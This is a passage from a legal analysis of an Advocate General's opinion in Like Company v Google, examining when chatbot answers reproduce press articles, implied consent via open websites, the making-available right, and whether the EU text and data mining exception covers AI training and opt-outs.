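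### Should the route to the article matter?

ChatGPT-6's analysis in Hetzscholdt names the characterisation of technical reproductions as one of the opinion's weaknesses. That characterisation is open to a serious objection. Suppose two chatbots each copy an article for two seconds and tell their users only that a singer wants to bring dolphins to a lake. If the first found the article on an open page and the second evaded a paywall, only the second infringes the reproduction right, even though the copies and answers are identical.

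On this view, the wrong is evading the paywall, which EU law already prohibits in Article 6. Also finding an infringement of the reproduction right would give the publisher some control over facts, contrary to recital 57. A publisher with exclusive news could put the story behind a paywall and then sue over an answer that took only the news.

Szpunar's approach is still easier to defend than this objection makes it look. The second chatbot's provider can still report the fact if it learns it lawfully, for instance from another newspaper, so the publisher has no monopoly over it. The temporary-copy exception has always depended on the copy's purpose, and *Filmspeler* shows that identical copies can have different legal status. Many publishers also use paywalls to recover the investment that Article 15 protects. The objection is stronger when a free website blocks scraping, because the provider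 has avoided no payment and anyone could have read the page.

Publishers can also object to this rule, because it lets Google copy thousands of articles from open websites to ground its answers and owe nothing for the copying, while a single evasion of a paywall can infringe. But software cannot read without copying, so if publishers could forbid every technical copy, they could in effect forbid chatbots from reading the news, even though the facts in it are free to use.

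### Whether an open website implies consent

Google argues that publishers implicitly consent to chatbots' use of their articles by keeping their websites open. If that were right, the consent would cover more than the exceptions do, because Google could say that publishers had accepted both the technical copies and answers that stay close to an article's wording.

Two lines of earlier case law make the argument plausible. In *Svensson* (2014), Swedish journalists objected to a website that linked to their newspaper articles. The Court of Justice held that anyone may link to a freely accessible article, because the people who follow the link are part of the public the newspaper published it for. The Court made an exception for links that get around a restriction such as a paywall. *Svensson* is about when a link reaches a new public, not strictly about consent, but it also starts from what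 the publisher chose to leave open.

The other line concerns image search and is closer to Google's position. In 2010 the German Federal Court of Justice considered an artist's complaint that Google displayed thumbnails of her pictures in its search results. She had made her website accessible to search engines and had not used the available technical means to keep them out. The court held that Google could treat this as consent to the thumbnails.

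Unlike a link or a thumbnail, a chatbot's answer may spare people the visit to the original. The Court of Justice has also limited how far permission can be inferred. In *Renckhoff* (2018), a pupil copied a photograph from a travel website, where it was free to view, and her school posted it online with her presentation. The Court held that the school needed the photographer's permission. In *Soulier and Doke* (2016), which concerned a French scheme for digitising out-of-print books, the Court accepted that consent can be implicit, but only if authors are actually informed of the future use and of how they can prevent it.

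Szpunar rejects Google's argument at point 227 because, as Schrepel reports, Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot. Blocking them can reduce a website's visibility in search, so a publisher's failure to block them is little evidence of whether it agrees to chatbot answers.

This reasoning is convincing for Google but less so for a company whose chatbot uses a separate bot. A publisher can block that bot without affecting its place in Google Search, so if it knows this and does nothing, its silence looks more like a choice. Even then, *Soulier and Doke* would require evidence that the publisher had been informed. Google introduced Google-Extended, a separate robots.txt setting for its AI products, only at the end of September 2023, more than three months into the period of the claim. Like Company can therefore also argue that its failure to use the setting before then was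 hardly consent.

Rejecting implied consent helps publishers most when an answer copies an article's form of expression, because the provider cannot then claim that an open page was a licence. It helps them much less when the answer contains only facts. A publisher could withdraw implied consent by posting a notice on its website, but Article 5(1) does not depend on the publisher's consent, so the notice alone would not stop a chatbot from making a temporary copy of an open page to report the news in it.

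## When an answer copies an article instead of reporting its facts

If a chatbot accessed an article lawfully, the publisher's claim depends on what the user reads in the answer. Google argues in its defence that Gemini merely refers to some of the facts, according to heise online's *Text generation*.

Under Szpunar's test, an answer reproduces an article if, rather than only relating its facts, it recognisably reuses the article's form of expression to such an extent that a user who reads the answer no longer needs to open the original. This wording is translated from the Spanish version of the press release of the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Hungarian court had asked about partly identical text. Under Szpunar's test, some identical text is not enough, and an answer can be recognisable without identical sentences.

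### Recognisability and substitution

The test has two elements, recognisability and substitution. To judge recognisability, a court can compare the answer with the article, looking for the same phrases, order and way of telling the story. For substitution, the answer must leave the reader with no need for the original.

The words "to such an extent" connect the two parts of the test. Suppose an answer gives all the facts of a story and borrows one striking phrase from the newspaper. The phrase is recognisable, but if the reader no longer needs the article, that is because of the facts, not the phrase. On the most natural reading of the test, this answer does not infringe.

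An answer can also be recognisable without replacing the article. If a chatbot reproduces the opening paragraph of a 5,000-word investigation, readers still need the rest to learn what the reporters found. The test as worded seems to allow this copying, even though a whole paragraph is hardly a "very short extract" and the reproduction right covers copying "in part". Publishers could fairly complain that the test protects whole articles much better than parts of them.

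Conversely, an answer can replace an article without copying its expression. An answer that gives a football score can make the match report unnecessary, but the publisher has no right over the score.

It is less clear which reader's need for the article counts. Someone who only wanted the score never needed the match report, but a supporter who wants to relive the match still does. If courts considered each actual user, the same answer could infringe for one and not for the other. They would probably have to imagine a reader who wants what the article offers, including the way it tells the story, and decide whether that reader would still need the article after reading the answer.

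French and Italian law already use a similar idea of substitution to define the very short extracts that the press publishers' right does not cover. In France, a service cannot rely on this exclusion if the extracts replace the publication or spare the reader from consulting it. In Italy, an extract falls outside the right only if the reader would still need to consult the full article. Substitution helps publishers in both countries because it can bring a short extract back under their right, whereas in Szpunar's test it is an additional thing they must prove.

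### Earlier rulings on copying a part

The *Infopaq* ruling of 2009, about the Danish media monitoring company, is the starting point for recognisability. Besides the exception for temporary copies, the Court of Justice considered whether printing eleven words from a newspaper article could be a reproduction. It held that copyright does not protect single words, but that an author can express creativity by choosing, ordering and combining them. Printing eleven words can therefore be a reproduction, and the Danish court had to decide whether it was for these extracts. The Court added that many short extracts could together reconstruct a longer passage. A chatbot user could also reconstruct a passage by asking a series of follow-up questions.

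In 2010 the English High Court applied *Infopaq* to the media monitoring service Meltwater. Maitland Chambers' *Newspaper Licensing Agency & 4 Ors v Meltwater Holding BV & Ors* (2010) summarises the rule as treating part of an article like the whole if the part contains elements of the author's own expression. According to DCC, an Australian intellectual property firm, the English judge found that the headlines in question were literary works, either on their own or in combination. An Australian judge in the *Fairfax* case had considered headlines as a class too insubstantial for copyright.

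Under Article 15, by contrast, a headline may well count as a very short extract, which the publisher's right does not cover. A service that displays a headline could then infringe the journalist's copyright without infringing the publisher's right.

In December 2025, the Court of Justice gave recognisability a more general role in copyright with its judgment in *Mio and konektra*, which concerned furniture designs. Szpunar was the Advocate General. The Court held that a judge must decide whether the creative elements of the protected work are recognisable in the other object. A similar overall impression is not enough.

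Both rulings concern originality. Like Company's right protects investment instead, so the company does not have to show that a journalist made creative choices in a sentence about dolphins. The better comparison is with other rights that protect investment, such as those of record producers and database makers.

In *Pelham* (2019), the hip-hop producer Moses Pelham had looped a two-second rhythm sequence from a 1977 recording by the German band Kraftwerk under a new song. The Court held that a record producer can prohibit the use of even a very short sample, unless the new recording changes it so much that listeners cannot recognise it. Szpunar, who also advised the Court in that case, had proposed a stricter rule with no allowance for unrecognisable samples.

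*CV-Online Latvia* (2021), another of Szpunar's cases, is closer to the substitution element. A specialised search engine copied and indexed job advertisements from a recruitment website. The Court held that this would infringe the website's database right only if it threatened the website's chance of recouping its investment.

| Right | What it protects | When taking a part infringes |
|---|---|---|
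| Author's copyright | Original expression | The part contains recognisable creative elements of the work |
| Record producer's right | Investment in a recording | Listeners can recognise the sample, however short |
| Database maker's right | Investment in obtaining, checking or presenting data | The part is substantial and taking it threatens the recovery of the investment |
| Press publishers' right, as Szpunar proposes | Investment in a press publication | The form of expression is recognisable to the extent that the user no longer needs the original |

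Szpunar's test resembles a combination of *Pelham* and *CV-Online Latvia*. It allows much more copying than *Pelham* alone, since nobody who heard the hip-hop song would have considered it a replacement for Kraftwerk's record.

Publishers have a good argument against this leniency. According to recital 57, their reproduction right has the same scope as the one in the InfoSoc Directive, under which neither authors nor record producers have to prove substitution. Google could reply that news is different because the public has a strong interest in its circulation, and that a right meant to protect investment should apply when copying puts that investment at risk. This explains why requiring substitution would be sensible, but the publishers' argument is closer to the text.

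### Why rewording is no defence

Szpunar does not accept paraphrase alone as a defence. According to KIberblick, this means in practice that summarising facts is allowed but closely retelling an article is not. A rule limited to identical words would be nearly useless against a language model, which can reword an entire article in seconds while keeping everything that made it worth reading.

Two serious arguments remain for leaving paraphrases outside the publishers' right. Article 15 gives publishers rights of reproduction and making available but no right over adaptations, and Google could argue that a thorough rewrite is an adaptation. Google could also argue by analogy with *Pelham*. A record producer's right covers the recording, so it generally does not stop another band from playing the same notes. A publisher's right would likewise cover the published text but not a new text that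 tells the same story.

The analogy is weaker than it looks, because much of a publisher's investment goes into writing and editing, and a close paraphrase uses the results of that work. The exclusion of "mere facts" in recital 57 would also be largely unnecessary if the right covered only identical wording. Szpunar's view therefore seems right for a paraphrase that follows an article sentence by sentence. The adaptation argument is stronger for a loose retelling or a translation. If Gemini translated a Hungarian article into English, the two texts would share almost no words, although the English version would present the same content in exactly the same way. It would be odd to prohibit the paraphrase and allow the translation, but lawyers have long treated translation as different from simple copying.

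Short paraphrases are less of a problem. Bonadio and Guadamuz conclude that summaries that paraphrase within "very short extracts" fall outside Article 15. Szpunar's test would usually lead to the same result, because two reworded lines seldom replace an article.

Anyone may reuse a fact, however much the publisher spent to find it. But some facts are hard to separate from their wording. If a mayor tells a newspaper "I will not resign", any accurate quotation must use the mayor's words. The publisher did not choose those words, so a court should give them little weight when it compares the texts. The selection of quotations from a long interview, however, may be part of the article's expression.

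Routine news raises a similar problem. In *Funke Medien* (2019), about leaked German military reports, the Court of Justice said that copyright does not protect a purely informative document if the information dictates how the author expresses it. The press publishers' right does not require originality, so it can cover a plain notice that a road is closed until Friday. But there are only a few natural ways to report the closure, and an answer that resembles the notice may just be reporting the fact.

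### A worked example

Imagine that a local news site publishes this invented report:

> For 31 years the *Marika* carried schoolchildren, and now and then a goat, across the bay at Nádfok. On Tuesday she crossed with nobody aboard but her captain, Ferenc Bódi, who rang the bell twice out of habit and tied her up for good. The council says the ferry lost 14 million forints last year, more than it spends on the village library. Bódi, who is 67, has asked for one thing: the bell.

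A user asks a chatbot what happened to the Nádfok ferry. The chatbot finds the report on an open page, with no technical barrier, and gives an answer that contains only facts:

> The ferry at Nádfok stopped running on Tuesday after 31 years. According to the council, it lost 14 million forints last year.

This answer does not infringe. It shares names and numbers with the report, but another newspaper would need the same ones to cover the story. Many users will not open the original, but under Szpunar's test the publisher has no remedy for that.

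Now suppose that the chatbot paraphrases the report closely:

> For 31 years the *Marika* carried pupils, and the occasional goat, across the bay at Nádfok. This Tuesday Captain Ferenc Bódi made the trip alone, rang the bell twice because he always had, and moored her for the last time. The boat lost 14 million forints last year, which the council says is more than the village library costs. The 67-year-old captain has asked only for the bell.

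Most of the phrases are new, but the answer keeps the goat, the solitary crossing and the comparison with the library, and it leaves the bell until the end, as the reporter did. A reader who knows the report would recognise it at once, and someone who has read the answer would have no reason to read the report. This answer probably infringes because the reporter chose these details and put them in this order to tell a small story. Google could argue that the goat and the bell are facts too, but the better view is that this only makes each detail free to use by itself. An answer that mentioned the bell in its first sentence and left out the goat would be much harder to classify.

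Finally, the chatbot might give a nearly verbatim answer:

> For 31 years the *Marika* carried schoolchildren, and occasionally a goat, across the bay at Nádfok. On Tuesday she crossed with nobody aboard but her captain, Ferenc Bódi, who rang the bell twice out of habit and tied her up for good. The ferry lost 14 million forints last year, more than the council spends on the library. Bódi, 67, has asked for one thing: the bell.

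This clearly infringes, despite the few small changes. A link below the answer would probably not help the provider either, because a reader who has the whole report doesn't need to click on it.

The publisher might lose if the report were only the opening of a long article about the decline of Hungary's village ferries. The chatbot's nearly verbatim answer would copy the same words and be just as recognisable, but a reader interested in the decline would still need to read the article.

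### Why the dolphin summary does not appear to infringe

Szpunar thinks Like Company's only example does not appear to meet the test, according to Rijo. According to ChatGPT-6's analysis, published by Hetzscholdt, this is because Szpunar saw no apparent reproduction of the article's protected expression.

The example is weak on recognisability because, apart from what Gemini made up, it seems to contain mainly the basic facts about a singer who wants dolphins in Lake Balaton, and the user had already mentioned those facts in the prompt.

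Substitution is more complicated, because a user who believed the summary may have felt no need to open the page, but anyone who wants to know what the article actually reported still needs to read it. If courts should imagine a reader who wants what the article offers, the dolphin summary doesn't meet this element either.

Like Company would do better to produce an accurate answer about another of its articles, ideally one that follows the article's telling closely.

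### Making an article available to the public

For making available, Szpunar adds that the article's form of expression must, as a rule, be recognisable *systematically* in the chatbot's answers to users' queries about the article. It must be recognisable to the same extent as for reproduction.

This condition fits the way chatbots work. The making-available right concerns access by a public, which the Court's case law defines as an indeterminate and fairly large number of people. A newspaper's website gives a public access as soon as an article is online, because anyone can open the same page. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so one close paraphrase reaches one person. If the chatbot regularly gives such answers to people who ask about the article, it provides access much as a website does, even though the wording varies.

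Publishers might want to prove making available as well as reproduction, because giving the public in Hungary access is easier to connect with the EU than making a copy on a foreign server.

#### Google's "new public" argument

According to William Fry, Google argues that Gemini reaches no "new public" because its users could have read the original online. A new public is people the rightholder did not have in mind when it first published the work.

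The argument comes from *Svensson*, the case about links to newspaper articles. The Court held that when someone communicates a work again by the same technical means, the rightholder can object only if the work reaches a new public. If the technical means differ, the rightholder doesn't need to show a new public. In *ITV Broadcasting* (2013), for example, a company that streamed television channels over the internet needed the broadcasters' permission even though its users were entitled to watch the same channels on television.

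Szpunar considers both possibilities, specific technical means and a new public, and does not accept Google's argument as a general defence.

*Renckhoff*, the case about a travel photograph on a school's website, is the best support for this result. The Court refused to apply the rule on links, because a link stops working when the photographer removes the picture, while a copy on another website remains. It treated visitors to the travel website as the only public the photographer had intended to reach, so the school's website reached a new public. A chatbot answer that reproduces an article is similar, because the user reads the text in the chatbot and the publisher cannot remove it.

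The comparison is imperfect because a grounded chatbot depends on the publisher's page or a stored copy of it. If Like Company deleted an article, Gemini would probably stop finding it once the search index was updated. In this respect, grounding is closer to a link than the school's copy was. But unlike a link, an answer that replaces the article doesn't take the reader to the publisher's page and its advertisements.

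The purpose of Article 15 is an even better reason to reject Google's argument. If free access for everyone ruled out a new public, a publisher with an open website could almost never use its making-available right against the news aggregators that EU lawmakers meant it to cover.

*GEMA v OpenAI*, a German case about song lyrics, also offers some support. A preliminary assessment in conference slides published by urheber.info (2025) treated a chatbot's users as a new public. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA, a music collecting society. It found the original elements of the lyrics recognisable in ChatGPT's answers and held that OpenAI had made the lyrics available to the public. However, lyrics are easier to recognise than news because a few lines of a song usually contain hardly any facts to report.

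Under Szpunar's condition, either side of the scholarly dispute over whether chatbots communicate articles to the public could be right, depending on the chatbot's output. A chatbot that gives only short paraphrases will rarely make an article's expression systematically recognisable, as the condition requires.

### How hard the test would be to apply

The line between a close paraphrase and a report of the facts is vague. Two judges could disagree about the ferry example, and a chatbot provider has to make this decision automatically for a huge number of answers. A word limit would be much easier to apply, but also easy to evade, because a provider could instruct its model to stay just below the limit or to change every sixth word. Courts already make similar comparisons in disputes about novels and songs, so vagueness alone is not a good reason to reject the test. The vagueness does make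 the first few judgments under the test very important.

Answers that combine several sources are harder cases. If Gemini writes one paragraph from five newspapers' reports, none of the five may be recognisable in it, yet a reader may no longer need any of them. The test gives providers a reason to mix sources, which could make answers more accurate but would leave each publisher with weaker grounds for complaint.

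It is hard to prove that answers copy an article "systematically", because the same question can produce different answers. Suppose a publisher asks about one article 100 times, and 30 answers follow it closely enough to meet the test. Sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 39%. Even if the publisher knew the rate was exactly 30%, whether that is systematic would depend on the word's meaning. A rate of 30% is too low if "systematically" means most of the time, but it should be enough if the word means that close copying is a regular result of how the service works, and not an accident.

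The publisher's choice of prompts also affects the result, since a request to repeat an article word for word will produce more copying than an ordinary question about the news. Szpunar's condition is about the answers to users' queries, so a fair test would use the kinds of questions real users ask. But the provider knows much more about those questions than the publisher does.

New tests would help Like Company little, because its claim covers a period that ended in May 2024. To prove a systematic pattern, it would need answers that people saved at the time or records from Google, if Google still has them.

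Lawful, facts-only answers take more visits away from some kinds of journalism than from others. A reader who already knows the main facts may still enjoy a long profile of the dolphin-loving singer, but a short report that a local road has closed offers little besides the fact. The test therefore protects features and distinctive writing much better than brief local news, even when the local news took more work to find.

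American law has recognised a limited right over facts in the news. In *International News Service v Associated Press* (1918), the US Supreme Court stopped a news agency from taking a competitor's fresh news and selling it as its own, even in different words. The protection applied only against competitors and only while the news had commercial value, so readers could still repeat what they had read. American courts have since narrowed this "hot news" doctrine considerably. A similar rule would help Like Company more than Szpunar's test does, but the Court of Justice could not easily adopt one, because recital 57 makes no exception for fresh news.

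## Whether training a model on news articles needs permission

Szpunar advises the Court not to decide in this case whether the text and data mining exception lets developers train AI models on protected works. He thinks it generally does, but he says so in the hypothetical part of the opinion, where some of his views are only provisional.

Keller called this "the billion-euro question" for AI training in the EU and expected the Court to address it eventually. The claimant in that case will probably be an author, because Szpunar thinks press publishers cannot use Article 15 against training.

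The press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union summarises only the result of this analysis. It does not mention the Advocate General's views on training outside the EU or on whether a trained model is itself a copy, and courts and scholars disagree about both issues.

### Training outside the EU

Szpunar first considers whether EU law can protect works against training outside the EU. If it cannot, a developer that does all its copying in the United States does not need the text and data mining (TDM) exception.

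The usual view is that Hungarian copyright law does not cover copying done abroad. EAPIL's *Which country's copyright law governs the training and development of generative AI* (2025), a post on a private international law blog, explains that a court applies the law of the country for which the rightholder claims protection, and then decides whether an infringement took place under that law. A publisher that relies on Hungarian law must therefore point to an infringing act in Hungary, and copying articles onto a server in Oregon would not qualify.

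The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, complicates this. It requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind Gemini, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and respecting opt-outs from data mining. Recital 106 implies that this duty applies even if all the training took place outside the EU, according to MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025). The aim is to stop developers from gaining an advantage by training where copyright rules are looser.

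Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, noted that copyright law regulates training where it happens, but the AI Act regulates any model that a provider offers to users in the EU. Milejska (2026) found that this conflict leaves developers outside the EU uncertain about the law, including whether rightholders can enforce an opt-out against them.

The two laws are compatible if the AI Act's duty is purely regulatory. The European Commission could then act against an American developer that ignored a Hungarian publisher's opt-out, but the publisher could not sue the developer for copyright infringement over copies it made in America. Under this reading, copyright remains territorial, but the publisher receives no compensation.

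In a separate case about an online edition of Anne Frank's manuscripts, an Advocate General appeared to treat access from the EU as enough for EU law to apply. The IPKat observed that this approach might make it easier for rightholders to enforce copyright against models trained abroad. But people in the EU can access only the finished model and its answers, not the copies the developer made during training, so the approach would help most if the model itself contained copies of protected works.

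### Which stages of training make copies

Szpunar concludes that training involves reproduction. He considers the stages before training together with training itself, and then turns to the finished model.

Before training, a crawler downloads web pages. The developer's software removes menus, advertisements and duplicate pages, then saves the remaining text, often for long enough to train several models. It converts the text to tokens and, during training, loads batches of them into the processors' memory. The saved dataset is the easiest copy to recognise, because it contains whole articles that anyone with access could read. The batches in memory also count as copies, even if they are held only briefly.

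The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) argues that any copy a developer makes, at any point, is a reproduction. It rejects the view of some developers and scholars that training involves no copying in the legal sense because the copies are only intermediate, the model is only "inspired" by the works, or training uses only their non-expressive parts.

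This is convincing for the dataset. A developer has to copy an article before a model can learn patterns from it. Bonadio and Guadamuz's argument that training only encodes statistical patterns is about what the model keeps afterwards.

The exception for temporary copies is unlikely to cover a dataset that a developer keeps for months. Developers that train in the EU without licences therefore depend mainly on the exception for text and data mining.

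### Whether a trained model is itself a copy

Under Article 4 of the CDSM Directive, anyone who relies on the text and data mining (TDM) exception may keep copies only for as long as the mining requires. A developer might delete its dataset after training but sell access to the model for years. If the model contains copies of articles, the exception may therefore not cover those copies.

If a model is itself a copy of the articles it was trained on, a company that lets Europeans download it may be distributing copies in the EU, even if it trained the model elsewhere. The argument is harder to make against a company that keeps its chatbot's model on American servers, because European users receive only the chatbot's answers.

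Courts in Munich and London reached different conclusions about this within a week of each other in November 2025. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the collecting society GEMA relied on nine German songs whose lyrics ChatGPT could produce from simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court found that the models had memorised the lyrics and so contained copies of them.

The Munich court also rejected OpenAI's defence under the TDM exception. According to Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law*, the judges held that the exception covers temporary analysis but not lasting copies inside a model. They refused to extend it by analogy because memorisation interferes with rightholders' ability to exploit their works. A Danish government expert group on copyright and generative AI has expressed similar doubts. The Munich ruling was open to appeal when issued.

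In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty abandoned its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court disagreed because the model's weights (the numbers set during training) did not store Getty's photographs. DWF's *Tech Data Insights* (2025) notes that the judgment does not decide whether training itself infringes. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on whether the model was an infringing copy.

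The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. The London court applied British law, which no longer follows new EU case law, and it had no evidence comparable to ChatGPT reproducing whole lyrics. Popular lyrics appear on thousands of websites, so they may occur many times in a model's training data. The model is much less likely to memorise a local news story that occurs there only once.

A sensible rule would treat a model as a copy of the works it can reproduce, but not of everything in its training data. But nobody can list in advance which works a model can reproduce. A developer might offer a model for years before a user found a prompt that made it reproduce an article.

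*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on The IPKat, argues in developers' defence that collecting lawfully accessible works and copying them during training fall within the definition of text and data mining, and that memorised passages may be "incidental inclusions". EU law has an exception for these that member states may adopt, which might cover a poster in the background of a film. The comparison works for a sentence that a model happens to retain, but less well for a song that a chatbot recites on request.

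### Why the TDM exception covers training

Szpunar considers the wording, context and purpose of the TDM exception and concludes that it covers training.

The directive's broad definition of mining covers "any automated analytical technique" for generating information from digital text and data. Training fits this definition reasonably well, because it involves automated analysis of which words tend to follow which. The definition does not limit what a company may do with the results of its analysis. An investment fund, for example, can mine news articles to decide which shares to buy, even though its aim is profit rather than knowledge. This weakens the objection that developers want a machine that can write and have no interest in the information as such.

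The context also favours developers. Article 3's research exception covers only research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine for scientific research. Article 4 has no such limits on who may mine or for what purpose, so it must cover some commercial mining. As for purpose, recital 18 lists "the development of new applications or technologies" among the uses of mining.

A German case has tested part of this reasoning. LAION, a non-profit, compiled a huge dataset of links to images, paired with descriptions, for training AI. It downloaded each image so that software could check whether the description matched. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION over one of his pictures.

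In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim because the research exception applied, and did not decide whether Article 4 also applied, according to the law firm REVERA. Hamburg's higher court upheld the result in December 2025 and accepted that Article 4 applied as well. It allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

The Hamburg rulings support Szpunar on copying to prepare training data, but LAION had not trained a generative model. In an earlier opinion on generative AI, the European Copyright Society (2025) said that the exception can cover some training operations, but certainly not every stage from preparing a dataset to the output a user sees. Szpunar's opinion is consistent with this because it treats training and answers separately, since permission to mine an article does not include permission to publish it.

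### Whether lawmakers meant to include generative AI

The best argument against Szpunar's reading is that lawmakers wrote the exception for a different activity and never considered the harm generative AI might do. The Commission's 2016 proposal contained only an exception for research. Parliament and the member states added the general one during negotiations, so the Commission did not examine it when studying the proposal's likely effects.

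The directive's treatment of payment strengthens the argument. Recital 17 says that the research exception would cause rightholders only minimal harm because its scope is limited, and concludes that member states should not provide compensation for mining under either exception. That makes sense for searching medical papers for links between genes and diseases, but less sense for training a model that generates articles in competition with the writers whose work it was trained on.

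Axel Voss, the German politician who steered the directive through the European Parliament, is among the critics. He wrote in a June 2025 draft report that the AI Act's reference to the directive "fails to provide an appropriate and proportionate solution", according to Wolters Kluwer's *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training?*. His role gives his criticism political weight, but one negotiator's view six years later is poor evidence of what the legislature intended.

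In 2024, however, the same institutions could have excluded generative AI from the TDM exception. Instead, they adopted the AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to respect the opt-outs that rightholders declare under Article 4. Wolters Kluwer points out that this duty makes sense only if the exception can apply to generative AI training. If developers needed permission for all training, rightholders would have no need to opt out.

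The AI Act tells developers to respect reservations, and it would be odd for the Court to interpret Article 4 in a way that left this duty with almost no effect. Critics can answer that a later law does not change what an earlier one meant, and that the Act only implies that material without a reservation is free to use.

The technology also already existed in some form in 2019. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on about eight million web pages, two months before the EU adopted the directive. Few lawmakers are likely to have foreseen ChatGPT, but laws often apply to inventions that lawmakers did not foresee. Article 15 also predates chatbots like Gemini, and publishers want the Court to apply it to those chatbots. They would therefore have difficulty arguing that the directive's exceptions do not cover new technology.

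The historical argument is therefore more persuasive as a reason to change the law, particularly the rule against compensation, than as an interpretation of the current text.

### The three-step test

Under the three-step test in EU law, an exception applies only in "certain special cases", and only if the use neither conflicts with a normal exploitation of the work nor unreasonably prejudices the rightholder's legitimate interests. The CDSM Directive applies this test to the exceptions for text and data mining (TDM), so opponents of unlicensed training could accept that training counts as mining and still argue that it fails the test. Szpunar concludes that training passes all three steps.

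#### A special case

Critics can say that copying much of the public web is hardly a special case. In 2000, a World Trade Organization panel applied a test with the same three steps to an American law that let many businesses play broadcast music without paying. The panel said an exception must be clearly defined and narrow, and the American rule failed for bars and restaurants partly because it covered most of them.

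Anyone can use Article 4, including the world's largest companies. Its defenders can reply that it covers only copies made for analysis, from sources the developer may lawfully access, and that rightholders can opt out. These conditions define the exception clearly, but they don't limit copying to a small amount. An objection based on the amount of copying would also threaten commercial search and research tools unrelated to generative AI.

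#### Normal exploitation

According to Schrepel, Szpunar notes that a market for training licences already exists (point 122). This appears to help rightholders, because selling such licences is now one way they earn money from their works. News agencies and newspapers have sold them to AI companies since 2023.

The argument is partly circular, because developers buy some licences out of fear that the law may require them, so the sales cannot prove that it does. The sales do show that developers are willing to pay for some text, perhaps because a licence gives them well-organised archives or protection from lawsuits.

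The opt-out is the best reason to think that the exception leaves the market for training licences intact. A newspaper can reserve its articles, and developers that train in the EU then need permission to use them. But the newspaper has much less to sell if developers can ignore the opt-out unnoticed, or if they took the text before the newspaper knew it had to object.

A model trained on news articles may also help someone start a rival news service. But if the rival's articles copy nothing from the originals, the publishers' loss comes from competition itself, which in Szpunar's view copyright does not prevent.

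#### Unreasonable prejudice

Szpunar accepts that free training would reduce licensing revenue (point 135). To find that the exception does not breach the third step, he must therefore consider that loss reasonable.

One consideration is the substantial transaction cost of individual licensing (point 137). If a developer needed licences from a million rightholders and spent €200 negotiating each one, negotiation alone would cost €200 million, and many rightholders would receive less than the €200 spent negotiating with them.

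This argument is strong for blogs and forum posts, because their authors are numerous and hard to find. It is weaker for newspapers, because a developer could reach many of them through a few dozen publishers and collecting societies. A standard payment could reduce the costs further, but Article 4 does not provide for one. Publishers could reasonably argue that some payment would make the loss much easier to justify.

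In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) argues that no rule can fully satisfy both sides, because easier access to training data means smaller direct benefits for its owners. Lawmakers therefore have to choose a balance between the two. He considers the EU's opt-out a balanced approach, although he thinks an unrestricted exception would produce more economic growth.

Biga adds that copyright still protects creators against what a model produces, even if training needs no permission. That protection covers copied articles, but it doesn't help a publisher whose work has improved a model that never repeats it.

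### Lawful access and pirate libraries

The lawful access condition excludes training text that a developer took from manifestly illegal sources or obtained by bypassing technical protection. According to KIberblick, Szpunar counts shadow libraries, which offer books and scientific papers online without permission, among these illegal sources.

In *Bartz v Anthropic*, a US federal judge applying American law also treated the source of a copy separately from its use in training. He held in June 2025 that training on books could be fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims.

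The word "manifestly" matters because a crawler that visits billions of pages will find some unauthorised copies. If someone pastes a newspaper article into an ordinary discussion forum, the developer has no obvious sign that the copy is illegal. Under Szpunar's approach, a developer should avoid known pirate libraries but probably need not investigate the origin of every page. Articles from a publisher with a strict paywall may therefore reach a training dataset through other people's copies.

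### How rightholders can opt out

Article 4 gives "machine-readable means" as an example of an appropriate way for rightholders to expressly reserve the use of online works. A valid reservation restores the rightholder's power to refuse or sell permission for training.

According to KIberblick, Szpunar mentions Google-Extended, as well as robots.txt in general, as a way to opt out. A publisher uses this setting by adding two lines to its robots.txt file, one that names Google-Extended and one that lists the pages Google may not use. The setting tells Google not to train future Gemini models on the text of those pages. It is not a separate crawler, and Google can still fetch the pages for search. Google therefore applies the setting internally, and publishers cannot observe whether it complies.

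Opting out through a website's terms of use is more controversial. *Text and data mining for AI training*, by the law firm Hannes Snellman, lists these terms among the ways to opt out, along with metadata (information about a page in its code). Szpunar thinks a reservation in the terms may be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it.

Under his condition, a reservation with the same wording might be invalid one year and valid in another. Something similar happened in the LAION case, where the website that hosted Kneschke's picture prohibited automated downloads in its written terms. The Hamburg Regional Court suggested that such terms could be machine-readable because modern software can interpret ordinary language. The higher court found no valid reservation because nothing showed that the technology available in 2021 could have processed it reliably.

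Today's language models can easily interpret a sentence like "You may not use our articles to train AI." But a crawler may download thousands of pages a second, and running a language model on every site's terms would make crawling more expensive. The terms might also be on a different page from the article or contradict the site's robots.txt file. It would be reasonable to expect a company whose business is building such models to check the terms anyway, but less reasonable to expect it of a small developer.

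A publisher's robots.txt file may name some bots and miss others. In 2024 the Amsterdam District Court held that Dutch press publishers had not validly reserved their rights against a media monitoring company, because their robots.txt files excluded only certain AI bots. The file also applies only to the publisher's own website, not to copies of an article republished elsewhere. A journalist who owns the copyright in an article usually has no control over the newspaper's robots.txt file.

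Szpunar considers common standards the ideal solution and thinks they are on the way. Biga likewise says that an effective opt-out requires standardised, machine-readable reservations. In *Copyright & AI*, an article on the technology industry's Project DISCO blog, Wham (2026) also supports international standards but warns that the Commission could make AI development harder and more expensive by requiring ineffective methods.

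Until a standard exists, courts have to decide who bears the risk of an unclear opt-out. Accepting any understandable objection would favour publishers. A short list of approved signals would favour developers, though it would also help small publishers by letting them copy a standard line into their websites without asking a lawyer whether it worked.

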